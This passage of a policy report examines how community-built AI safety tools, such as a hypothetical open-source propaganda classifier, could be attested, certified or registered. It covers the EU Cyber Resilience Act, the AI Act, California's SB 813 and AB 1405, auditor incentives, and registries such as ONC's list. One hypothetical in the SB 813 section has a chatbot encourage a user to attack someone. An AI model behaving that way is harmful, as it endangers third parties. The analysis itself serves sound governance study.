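Article 25 of the Cyber Resilience Act empowers the European Commission to set up voluntary programmes that can produce evidence about such projects by assessing whether open-source software meets all or some of the Act's security requirements. Developers, users and other third parties can carry out the assessments. According to Springlex's copy of the recitals, manufacturers who build the software into their products, and national or EU administrations, should also be able to start or finance an assessment.

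This flexibility would suit the classifier. The video site, the forum and the chatbot company could jointly hire a laboratory to assess release 2.3, and the volunteers would not have to sign anything. The Act is about cybersecurity, however, so a favourable assessment might show that the volunteers handle vulnerability reports properly, but not how much propaganda the classifier catches. To use the same arrangement for AI safety tools, a regulator would first have to write requirements for accuracy.

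The European Commission does not appear to have used this power yet. In late August 2026, the timeline on its *Cyber Resilience Act* page listed delegated acts (detailed rules the Commission adopts under a law) on other subjects, but no delegated act or study on attestation. The timeline may be incomplete. Some of the Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and the whole Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers may therefore have to start checking their open-source components before any official programme exists to help them.

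### The dispute over signed statements

Open-source organisations disagree about whether such a programme would help them. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) argues in favour on behalf of the Open Regulatory Compliance (ORC) group, which brings open-source organisations together to prepare for the Act. The group's immediate concern is duplicate requests. Every manufacturer has to check its components, and if each sends its own questionnaire, the maintainers of a popular package could face what the group calls a "denial-of-service attack". With one standard document, maintainers could give every manufacturer the same reply.

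The group also sees attestation as a way to raise money, because manufacturers could pay directly for the security work behind a statement. It wants several levels of attestation, with a free basic level as the default, so that a small project could choose one it could meet. The programme would remain voluntary, and a project would not break the law by declining the higher levels. Manufacturers would remain liable for their own risk assessments.

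Neag had published objections to similar proposals by January 2026, three months before the ORC group's statement. He mainly worries that liability would move from manufacturers to volunteers. He argues that even a voluntary attestation is a statement of assurance, and that companies would inevitably use it in contracts, audits and disputes about blame. A licence disclaimer might then protect a maintainer less if they had also signed an attestation.

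A draft European standard intended to support the Act includes a sample agreement between a manufacturer and its suppliers, with a table that makes suppliers responsible for tasks such as verifying vulnerabilities. The drafters mainly had commercial suppliers in mind. But Neag warns that if manufacturers apply the sample to open-source projects, the result could be "phantom liability", in which a document makes maintainers responsible for a product they do not sell, even if they signed nothing.

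Neag also argues that attestations become outdated, because each one describes the software at one moment, and the software may have changed by the time a manufacturer has built it into a product. Maintainers do not decide how another company configures their software, and stewards rarely direct day-to-day development, so neither can vouch for the finished product.

Experience in the United States gives his case some support. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency created an attestation form for companies that sell software to the government. According to Neag, buyers later suggested using it for open-source projects, almost all of which refused. He reports that the signed forms did not measurably improve security. But the agency designed the form for commercial vendors, so the refusals don't show that open-source projects would reject a form written for them.

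Both sides want manufacturers to remain liable, and both insist that participation be voluntary. They differ over how buyers would behave. If two packages do the same job and only one has an attestation, a cautious purchasing department will probably choose the attested one. This gives the other project a strong incentive to sign, even if the law makes signing optional. The ORC group recognises the risk of indirect pressure on small projects, but its statement does not explain how to prevent it.

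Neag's point about control is strongest against broad claims. The volunteers cannot truthfully attest that the classifier is safe in the chatbot, because they don't know what sensitivity the company has chosen or what it does with a flagged answer. They could still attest that they built release 2.3 from a particular commit and knew of no unfixed vulnerability on a certain date. Going out of date is also less of a problem for a dated statement about one release, as long as readers don't apply it to the next. Such a narrow statement would spare the volunteers some repetitive questions, but it would be of little use to someone the classifier had harmed.

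### When the integrator answers for everything

Neag would leave the responsibility with the integrator, the company that builds a component into its product. The Cyber Resilience Act already takes a similar approach. Its recitals require manufacturers to exercise due diligence over every component, including free software that nobody has placed on the market. Depending on the risk, a manufacturer might check whether a component receives regular security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities, or run extra security tests.

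A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must tell the maintainers, deal with the problem and share any fix it has developed. The duty to handle vulnerabilities covers the whole product, so the manufacturer cannot excuse a flaw on the grounds that volunteers wrote the faulty part.

Neag wants projects to help by publishing evidence that software can read, instead of signing forms. One example is a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that developers can generate with each build. Another is a standard-format notice of whether a newly discovered vulnerability affects a product. A signed build lets the recipient confirm where a release came from. Projects can produce most of this automatically, so it can stay current without much work. The integrator has to decide what it means. Tidepool gave the FDA a bill of materials too, so a company that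 takes on the role of a tool's manufacturer needs similar evidence about the parts it did not write.

For the classifier, this arrangement puts responsibility on the companies that make many of the important decisions. The forum lowered the sensitivity, and only the forum can explain why. The video site decides whether a moderator looks at each flag before a post disappears. An adopter or a steward could warn against a poor choice but would usually not know that a company had made one.

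Machine-readable evidence has a serious gap, however, because most of it concerns security and origin. A perfect bill of materials would not reveal that the classifier wrongly flags Arabic news reports. The volunteers could fill some of the gap by publishing test results for each language in a standard format with each release, but the integrator would be relying on the volunteers' own tests unless it repeated them.

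Repeating the tests would be hard for small companies. To show that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 lawful posts, a company would have to run it on about 30,000 lawful posts without a single wrong flag. That is more posts than the forum's users write in a month, though the video site could manage it easily. If all three companies ran full tests, they would also duplicate one another's work. The Act's duty to share repairs covers security vulnerabilities but not what companies learn about a filter's accuracy.

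### The AI Act's own Article 25

Article 25 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act lets the Commission create programmes for assessing open-source software, while Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act excuses the makers of open-source components from a duty to supply information.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that supplies a tool or component for a high-risk AI system normally has to give the system's provider documentation and other help. High-risk systems include some that governments use in law enforcement. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, explains that suppliers are exempt if they release the component under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, or components that their makers monetise. Putting code in a public repository does not count as monetising it.

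The volunteers would therefore not have to provide documentation under Article 25(4) if a company built their free classifier into a high-risk system. The company would still have to meet the Act's requirements for the whole system, which might be difficult if the volunteers ignored its questions. According to Osborne, the Act encourages open-source developers to publish model cards and similar documents but does not require it. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

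It may be harder to tell whether the exemption covers guard models. Many are large language models that developers have adapted to screen text, and one that kept enough of its general abilities might count as a general-purpose model. It would then not qualify for the exemption, although a narrow classifier doing the same job would.

### Where a harmed person can turn

Suppose a journalist posts a lawful report in Arabic that includes a few seconds of an extremist video. The classifier flags it, and the video site removes the post and closes her account. She has never heard of the volunteers or agreed to their licence. She might be able to sue them for negligence in some countries, but she would have to find a dozen people in several jurisdictions and persuade a court that they owed her a duty of care. Even if she won, she would probably not recover much.

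An attestation would not help the journalist much. A laboratory could be correct in certifying that release 2.3 met security requirements even if the tool had made a mistaken removal. Attestations mainly inform the companies that buy or use software. She might cite one as evidence, but the signatory would usually owe her nothing. If a steward supported the project, the authorities could ask it to cooperate over a security risk, but a mistaken removal is not a security risk, and they could not fine the steward in any case.

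The video site is the obvious party for the journalist to hold responsible. It chose the classifier, let it remove posts without human review and closed the account, which only the site can restore. Holding the integrator responsible therefore works better for her than attestation does. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law, divides responsibility in a similar way. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but covers a company that builds such software into its product. It compensates people mainly for injury and damaged property, so it would do more for a patient with a faulty insulin pump than for the journalist.

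If only the integrator is answerable, a fault that affects many people may be fixed in one product and remain in others. The video site might restore the journalist's account and raise its threshold for Arabic, while the forum and the chatbot company kept using the unchanged classifier. None of the three has to repair the tool for the others. An adopter with duties like Tidepool's would have to record the complaint, find out whether the classifier was at fault and, if so, correct its own version for everyone who used it.

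The strongest arrangement would therefore make the integrator answerable to the person harmed and an adopter answerable for the tool itself. The FDA's requirement that Tidepool and the device makers agree in advance who investigates each complaint would be worth copying, because otherwise the site could blame the classifier and the adopter could blame the site's settings. If nobody will adopt a tool, a regulator should at least bar the integrator from passing its liability on to the volunteers. Attestations can make the integrator's checks cheaper, but a regulator should not rely on them alone.

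An adopter also needs the money to meet its obligations. A new charity with one part-time engineer could become the classifier's legal manufacturer and still be unable to investigate complaints quickly or pay compensation. A regulator that accepts an adopter as the responsible party should ask about its funding and insurance as well as its software.

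## Certifying the assessors instead of the tools

Finding a responsible owner for every community-built tool would take years, and many tools would never get one. A regulator can avoid most of that work by approving the organisations that test AI systems and letting them choose the tools. An assessor that relied on a bad benchmark would then have to defend its choice, even if a dozen volunteers had written the benchmark. California passed a law of this kind in September 2026, though it is voluntary and much weaker than the theory behind it calls for.

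### Regulatory markets

The theory comes from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Hadfield is the legal scholar who proposed the register of AI models, and Clark works for Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments face two problems with AI. Officials cannot turn an aim such as fairness into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with the technology. If officials leave the details to industry standards bodies, engineers end up making choices about values that voters cannot influence. Their example is an ISO/IEC report that offers statistical measures of bias in AI. Courts treat statistics as only one kind of evidence of discrimination and, unlike a standards committee, are ultimately accountable to the public.

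Under their proposal, the government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as the frequency of illegal content online, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Companies must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. That regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations, while the government audits the regulator's results. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, specifies that several regulators should hold licences in each field so that they compete, and that each must keep achieving the outcome to keep its licence.

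Suppose a government limited how much terrorist propaganda a site could leave up and how many lawful posts it could wrongly remove. One private regulator might test each site's filter on the volunteers' labelled posts. A rival might pay people to check random samples of live posts. The government would compare the sites that each regulator supervised, so it would not have to decide in advance which method was better. A regulator with a misleading test set should eventually get worse results.

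Hadfield and Clark describe a more prescriptive approach in China, where a technical standard for generative AI requires developers to assemble at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. Developers know exactly what to aim for, but because they also assemble the questions, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. A private regulator could replace a weak test without waiting for a committee to revise the standard.

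Competition is also supposed to lead firms to invest in better methods. Hadfield and Clark want independent firms to take over some of the red-teaming (trying to make a model produce harmful output) that AI companies now do themselves. They doubt that the public sector would build the necessary technology. *Regulatory Markets* was a major inspiration for *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which likewise relies on competing private bodies to discover better ways of governing AI.

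### What SB 813 requires

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, borrows the idea of approved private assessors. Some online summaries still describe earlier drafts. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), for example, reproduces the final text beneath a summary that describes a state AI commission. The final text creates no such commission and gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government.

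The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The agency then has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria for approval and the procedures for withdrawing it. The law sets no date for approving the first organisation.

An approved organisation becomes an independent verification organisation (IVO), an AI auditor that the agency has designated as having shown expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. Applicants must show their qualifications, address the agency's criteria and supply documents that let the agency check their claims. They must also state the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they propose to use, so an applicant that planned to run Inspect with benchmarks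 from Inspect Evals would have to tell the agency.

The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether applicants can assess risks, have enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and remain independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies a reasonable market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency must report their findings to the state legislature.

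Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. It must summarise its standards and methods and disclose changes to its application, so an IVO that replaced a broken benchmark would presumably have to report the change. It must also disclose changes in governance or funding that affect its independence. An IVO can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it generally has to describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years.

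The procedures for suspending or terminating a designation must cover failure to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity. They must also cover conduct that reasonably casts doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. An IVO that used a flawed benchmark in good faith could probably keep its designation unless the mistake was bad enough to cast doubt on its competence. The March 2025 draft was stricter because it let the state withdraw an assessor's approval if a model the assessor had certified caused significant harm.

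SB 813 leaves out much of what makes a regulatory market work. The state sets no outcome for IVOs to achieve, and IVOs cannot penalise anyone. Companies do not have to hire one, and the law expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California.

### What an audit is worth in court

Early drafts gave companies a strong reason to volunteer for certification, because it would have protected them from lawsuits. Under the March 2025 version, the state Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A certificate would have been an affirmative defence, so a defendant could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that the product was certified at the time, unless the misconduct was intentional.

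The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), described this as near-total immunity. It gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have held either the company or the software's developer liable.

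The committee's staff warned that developers would have little economic reason to keep looking for dangers once they had a certificate. Companies that used a certified product would have a reason not to look, because knowing about a danger might help prove intent. Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, added that courts could already consider whether a company had followed an independent standard. A good standard would therefore help a careful company even without a special defence.

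Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would presume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care unless there was evidence to the contrary. The amendment protected only developers, so a company that carelessly deployed someone else's certified model could no longer rely on the certificate. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this version, dated 1 May 2025.

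The presumption was gone from the bill by January 2026. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) does not list it among the bill's provisions, although a note on court costs still mentions one, apparently left over from the previous year. The analysis does not explain the removal, but objections to immunity were probably a major reason, because even a presumption makes it harder for an injured person to win a lawsuit.

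A weaker provision came in July 2026. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, it makes the fact that someone performed an audit under a standard identified through the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists the provision among the amendments that McNerney accepted, and the final law keeps it almost unchanged.

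Suppose the chatbot company develops its own model and has an approved assessor examine it. The company then carelessly ignores reports that its propaganda filter misses Arabic material, and the chatbot encourages a user to attack someone. The victim sues the company for negligence.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of the assessment on the victim's claim |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification defeats the claim, because the company was careless but did not intend the harm |
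| May 2025 | The court presumes that the company took due care until the victim produces evidence that it did not |
| January 2026 | The bill gives certification no listed effect |
| September 2026 (final) | The court can consider the audit along with the other evidence |

The final provision refers only to the fact that an audit took place, not to its result, so the victim could presumably use an unfavourable audit to show that the company knew of a danger. It applies only to audits under "a standard identified under this chapter", but the agency's main task is to publish criteria for assessors, not standards for AI systems, so courts may have to decide which standards count. A court could probably have considered a careful audit without the provision, so it gives companies little new reason to hire an IVO.

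### Registered auditors and compulsory audits

A companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit must first register with the Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes an earlier version that would have started in 2027 and applied only to audits that a state statute required.

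AB 1405 does not require companies to have audits. The Assembly committee reported in July 2026 that California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, despite numerous attempts. It suggested that lawmakers had lacked a robust framework for deciding who could do the audits and to what standard. AB 1405 and SB 813 provide part of that framework, which may make a future requirement easier to pass.

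Auditors can register without having their competence tested first. An auditor pays a fee and submits information, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. If it makes no such claims, it apparently has nothing to justify. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist, but many AI safety properties have none.

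The duties during an audit are more demanding. Auditors must assign people with the necessary expertise and keep the evidence behind their results for ten years. They must also report what they did not assess and any material gaps in their access. If an audit was supposed to cover a chatbot's answers in English and Arabic but the auditor tested only English, the auditor would have to disclose this in the report. Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

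Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. According to the Assembly committee, the law covers developers of large AI models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether they have substantially complied with the law. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, and its report must describe its methods and any conflicts of interest. State officials can read the full report, and the public gets a summary.

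An auditor in Illinois can therefore count on some demand for its services, unlike an IVO in California. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further by combining compulsory audits with licensed assessors. Two members of Congress released it for discussion in June 2026. A federal centre would license IVOs, and large developers would have to retain one for checks twice a year. The centre could suspend or revoke an IVO's licence and refer matters to the Attorney General for enforcement. This is closer to a regulatory market than SB 813 is, although the IVOs would check compliance with the Act rather than compete to achieve an outcome by their own methods.

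### Where community-built tools come in

None of these laws approves individual testing tools. An IVO could use Inspect, the volunteers' labelled posts or software it wrote itself. The agency would see the choice in the application, but SB 813 does not require it to rule on each benchmark.

Certifying the assessors spares volunteers most of the paperwork of certification. When volunteers publish a new release, the IVO can test it and start using it without waiting for a regulator. The IVO also has the staff and income that volunteers lack, and its reputation depends partly on whether its tools work.

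But the volunteers would gain no official recognition to show other users. And if an IVO advertised that it used their test set, a buyer could easily assume that California had approved the test set too. SB 813 requires the agency to publish a disclaimer that it does not endorse any AI system or model. The disclaimer would cover a guard model, but it does not mention benchmarks or testing software.

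Approving assessors also does not ensure that anyone checks a shared tool properly. Five IVOs might each spend money verifying the same Inspect Evals benchmark, as some of its government users already did, or each might assume that the others had verified it. If nobody had verified it and it contained an error, a company that hired a second IVO to confirm the first one's result could get the same wrong answer. SB 813 does not require an IVO that finds an error to tell the tool's maintainers, whereas the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in open-source components.

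Independence rules create another difficulty. AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own work, including anything they materially developed "for the auditee". Suppose an auditor's engineers contributed code to the volunteers' classifier, and the auditor then had to audit a chatbot company that uses it. The engineers wrote the code for an open project, not for the company, so that example might not apply, but the more general ban on conflicts of interest might still rule the auditor out. A strict interpretation would discourage auditors from contributing to the tools they know best.

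The rule also applies to auditors but not to the people who write their tests. An independent auditor could evaluate the chatbot company's filter with a test set written by the volunteers who built it. The filter would probably do well, since the volunteers are likely to have thought of the same kinds of propaganda when they wrote both. An IVO ought to use at least one test set from someone else.

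Competition may also make tools less open. If a private regulator invests in a better test to attract customers, publishing the test would let rivals copy it. SB 813 allows IVOs to redact trade secrets, and AB 1405 has a similar provision for audit procedures. A public regulator that wanted open tools to benefit from this investment would have to require or pay for some sharing.

A June 2026 draft of SB 813 would have given outside developers a more direct role. It would have created a process for independent experts to submit advanced safety standards, for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum, to the proposed commission. The volunteers could perhaps have submitted a written method for measuring propaganda filters. The final law has no such process, so open-source developers who want to influence the state's criteria will have to use consultation or the working groups. The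 law does not name these developers among those the agency should consult, but it does list academics, civil society organisations and "any other relevant stakeholders".

### How much an auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, focuses on the depth of an audit. It calls for outside experts to verify leading AI developers' safety and security claims, with secure access to the developers' unpublished information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest covers time-limited audits, and the highest involves continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

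SB 813 has no similar scale. An IVO could spend a week testing a chatbot through its public website or six months examining the company's internal records, and either assessment would carry the name of a state-designated organisation. A reader would need to know which kind of assessment the IVO had done.

Community-built tools are probably more useful for shallower audits. Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark on it, and another tester can repeat the work. But a benchmark cannot show that a company ignored an employee's warning or left a failed test out of its safety report. However good their software is, auditors need documents and interviews to find that out.

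### A single standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more centralised system in July 2026. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a US standards body to test the most capable models. He would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open source. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that independent members would hold a majority and that Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

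The body would count a model as "frontier" if it scored above certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks the body chose. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Once the tests proved reliable, developers could deploy a frontier model in the United States only if it passed them. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country. Less capable models, including those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt, so the volunteers' classifier would not need approval.

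Hassabis does not say who would represent open source. The representatives might come from companies that release AI models openly, or they might be people who maintain tools such as Inspect. The two groups' interests can differ, because a company with a model to release may prefer an easy test, while a maintainer mainly wants the test to work. Maintainers on the board could at least point out errors in public benchmarks before the board relied on them.

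Public benchmarks might have a smaller role over time. Hassabis wants the body to update its evaluations regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and eventually to write its own secret tests so that developers cannot train their models on the questions. It could still run these tests on open software, so outsiders could inspect the scoring code but not the answer key. He also wants third-party auditors to help with the assessments and develop new benchmarks, so approved assessors could work alongside the central body.

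In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, the blogger thezvi quotes several critics, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objects that the proposal has no plan for what to do once the body finds a model is dangerous. The objection is not entirely fair, since a model that failed a compulsory test could not go on sale in the United States, and Hassabis suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown. But it has some force, because a ban on deployment would not necessarily stop a company from using a dangerous model internally or protect the model from theft.

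A single body would have no competitors trying to win customers with easier tests. But it would have less incentive to improve its methods, and a mistake in one of its tests would affect every developer.

### Whether assessors would compete on leniency

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff warned that private certification could create a "race to the bottom", in which assessors lower their standards to attract clients. Experience in other industries, where companies usually pay their own auditors, supports this concern. The early bill increased this risk because it would have given companies legal protection whichever assessor they chose, which would have encouraged them to choose the most lenient one.

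Hadfield and Clark's answer is that the government can withdraw a lenient regulator's licence, but they accept that the threat has to be realistic. Whether it is depends partly on money. Suppose that leniency would bring an assessor extra profit of G, that losing its approval would cost it V, and that the chance of losing it is p. An assessor that cares only about profit will be lenient if

G > p × V.

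If an assessor gains $500,000 from being lenient and loses $4 million if punished, the state has to catch and punish more than one lenient assessor in eight to make leniency unprofitable. But if the assessor loses only $400,000, leniency pays even if the state catches and punishes every offender.

V may well be low under SB 813. An IVO that lost its designation could still sell voluntary assessments, since companies do not need an IVO. Removal from AB 1405's registry would be a more serious penalty, because the auditor could no longer conduct covered audits. The agency would first have to give the auditor written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the decision, which is fair to the auditor but delays removal. Compulsory audits would make both penalties more effective by making approval more valuable.

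The state also has to detect leniency. This is fairly easy for frequent harms, since an official can sample posts every week to see whether one assessor's clients leave up more propaganda than another's. It is much harder for rare disasters. Suppose that a careful assessor's clients each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a careless assessor's clients each have a 1% chance. Each assessor supervises five developers for ten years. If the risks are independent, the chance of no catastrophe among the careful assessor's clients is

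0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95%,

and among the careless assessor's clients it is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

Two assessors would most likely both have perfect records after a decade, even if one had allowed ten times as much risk as the other. A government that waited for outcomes would learn which assessor was careless only after a disaster.

For risks like these, the state has to check an assessor's work directly. It could repeat a sample of the tests, or give the assessor a model with a known fault and see whether the assessor finds it. Open tools would make this easier. If an IVO had used a public benchmark and kept Inspect's logs, a state engineer with access to the model could rerun the same test and compare the results. If the test were proprietary, the IVO would first have to hand over its software and explain how it worked.

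Withdrawing approval is also a weak threat if few other assessors can take over the work. In 2025, Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify under the bill. If California designates only two IVOs, withdrawing approval from one would give the other a monopoly, so the agency might hesitate. Community-built tools could help here too, because a new assessor can start with Inspect and public benchmarks instead of paying to develop everything itself.

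## What a public registry records and what a listing proves

An approval is useful to outsiders only if they can look up what it covers and whether it still applies. California's auditor registry will list people and firms, but a registry of safety tools would need more detailed entries because two releases of the same tool can behave very differently.

### The parts of an entry

Each entry should record the approval of one exact version of a tool, identified by a release number and a cryptographic fingerprint. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file is altered. The forum can then calculate the fingerprint of its own copy and check whether it matches the one in the registry.

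Users also need to know which requirement the classifier met, who assessed it, how it was tested and what the results were. Recording the method and the assessor also lets the authority search for every approval that depended on a test set later found to have wrong labels, or on a laboratory that later lost its accreditation.

The other fields limit the approval. Conditions of use specify the settings and purposes that the tests covered, and an expiry date forces someone to review the tool again. A list of known defects warns users about problems found after the tests. The status history should keep every earlier status with its dates, so someone who complains in June about a removal in May can check whether the approval was in force in May.

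Suppose that a charity has adopted release 2.3 and a regulator has certified it for English and Arabic. Four months later, on 1 June 2027, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Propaganda classifier, release 2.3, with fingerprints of the code and model parameters |
| Responsible party | The charity, with its contact details |
| Other software needed | The open language model on which the classifier runs, version 4 |
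| Requirement | Version 1: with 95% confidence, catch at least 85% of terrorist propaganda and wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 lawful posts, in each language |
| Method and assessor | Upload test, version 1.1; an accredited laboratory, January 2027 |
| Evidence | English: caught 900 of 1,000 propaganda posts, flagged none of 30,000 lawful posts. Arabic: caught 880 of 1,000, flagged none of 30,000. Test logs attached |
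| Conditions of use | Text that users upload; default sensitivity; a person reviews every flag |
| Expiry | 31 January 2028 |
| Known defects | Confirmed: flags Arabic news reports that quote extremists. Reported but unconfirmed: misses Arabic written in Latin letters |
| Status history | 1 February 2027: certified for English and Arabic. 20 May 2027: suspended for Arabic |

### What users can conclude from the sample entry

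The forum's lawyer can conclude that a competent laboratory tested release 2.3 and that the release's English results met a published requirement. If the fingerprints match, the forum is running the same software. The lawyer can also estimate the moderators' workload. With 20,000 lawful English posts a month, the forum should see fewer than two false alarms a month on average, provided its posts resemble those in the test.

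But the approval doesn't cover the lower sensitivity the forum uses. The chatbot company can't rely on the entry at all, because the laboratory tested the tool on uploads, not on a chatbot's answers. The entry also doesn't cover release 2.4, even if the volunteers made only small changes.

An unlisted filter may be just as good as the classifier, since its developers may never have applied. Equally, an empty defects field would not mean that a tool had no defects. The Arabic fault shows how a test can miss one. Suppose that only 1 in 50,000 lawful posts is a news report of the kind the classifier wrongly flags. The chance that a random sample of 30,000 posts contains no such report is

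(1 − 1/50,000)^30,000 ≈ 55%.

The laboratory could easily have done its work properly and never seen the problem.

The entry could also help the journalist whose Arabic report the video site removed. If the site removed it on 10 May, the status history would show that the classifier was still certified for Arabic. It would also show that the certification required a person to review each flag, which the site did not do. The entry alone would not prove that the site had broken the law, but it would make it harder for the site to blame the regulator's approval.

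### The US list of certified health software

The closest real example is ONC's *Certified Health IT Product List (CHPL)*, the US government's list of certified health record software. Every product on the list has passed tests at an accredited laboratory and received a certificate from an authorised certification body. Hospitals use the list to generate an identification number that they need for some Medicare programmes.

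Even a product's identifier records details of its certification. ONC's *CHPL Public User Guide* (May 2022) gives the example 15.04.04.2891.Sunr.AM.02.1.170929, the identifier for Sunrise Ambulatory Care. It includes the edition of ONC's requirements (2015), codes for the laboratory, certification body, developer, product and version, and the date of certification (29 September 2017). The "02" relates to certification inherited from an earlier version, and the "1" means the product needed additional software to meet the requirements.

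The full listing includes test details, such as the procedure version and the software tool that the laboratory used. Buyers can use these details to check whether two certified products faced the same test. Developers must also disclose any extra costs of using certified features. According to Drummond's *Understanding ONC Surveillance After Certification*, the list includes these disclosures.

A product's status can be active, retired, suspended, terminated or withdrawn, and the list distinguishes actions by ONC from actions by a certification body. One status is for products that developers withdraw while they are under surveillance or review, so that a withdrawal during an investigation doesn't look routine. The ONC guide also describes separate pages for decertified products and banned developers. Searches leave out retired, terminated and withdrawn products by default, so someone looking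 for an old product may wrongly assume it was never certified.

The list also records what happens after certification. According to ONC's *Upgrading the Certified Health IT Product List*, certification bodies have to check products in places such as clinics and hospitals, at random and in response to complaints. They publish any failure to meet the requirements (a "non-conformity") and parts of the developer's plan to correct it. If the developer doesn't carry out the plan, ONC expects the certification body to suspend or terminate the certificate.

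Certification bodies post non-conformities weekly and other surveillance results quarterly. But ONC's *Surveillance on the Certified Health IT Product List* warns that a product with no listed non-conformities may still have some, perhaps because nobody has checked it recently or an investigation is still going on. A listed non-conformity can also be minor and does not necessarily mean the product is defective.

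In *DYK*, a post for ONC, Ardaya, Urioste and Monk (2022) counted 993 non-conformities on the list since 2016 and found only two products with any still open. This suggests that certification bodies usually follow up on the problems they find. The count doesn't show how many problems they missed, and a low count could mean either that products are good or that few people are looking.

A registry of AI safety tools could copy most of this structure, but it would need to add measured error rates and a better way to identify developers. ONC's list gives each developer a four-digit code, which works for a company but not for a dozen volunteers.

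### The OECD's catalogue

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a much less selective list, the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone can submit an entry, including for someone else's tool. The catalogue covers software, written procedures and training materials.

*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) counted 938 tools in the OECD's catalogue on 17 July 2025. The OECD added at least 20 more in October and November 2026, but it also removes old entries. Of the 938 tools, 24 were trust or quality marks, schemes that label AI systems as trustworthy if they meet certain criteria. A listing doesn't mean the OECD has approved the scheme or the systems that carry its label.

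The OECD also imports popular open-source projects automatically from GitHub, a website where developers share code. It measures popularity by how many people have bookmarked or copied a project. ChatGPT then fills in fields such as a tool's purpose and intended users, and the OECD reviews the results. The OECD's explanation gives the popularity cut-off as the top 1% of projects in one place and the top 10% for each AI principle in another. Either cut-off would favour established projects over the volunteers' classifier, but the volunteers could submit it themselves.

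How closely anyone checks submissions is unclear. The OECD says its staff vet them for accuracy and objectivity, but in a disclaimer on the same page it describes the tools as "not vetted or endorsed". In separate disclosures, it says it does not independently verify what contributors submit. Staff probably check that an entry is relevant and fairly described, without testing whether the tool works.

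The range of entries supports that interpretation. In summer 2026 the OECD added Amazon's commercial AI model Nova Premier and a product that monitors Amazon's buildings for unusual water use to its list of tools for trustworthy AI. The water product may be useful, but most people would not expect to find it there.

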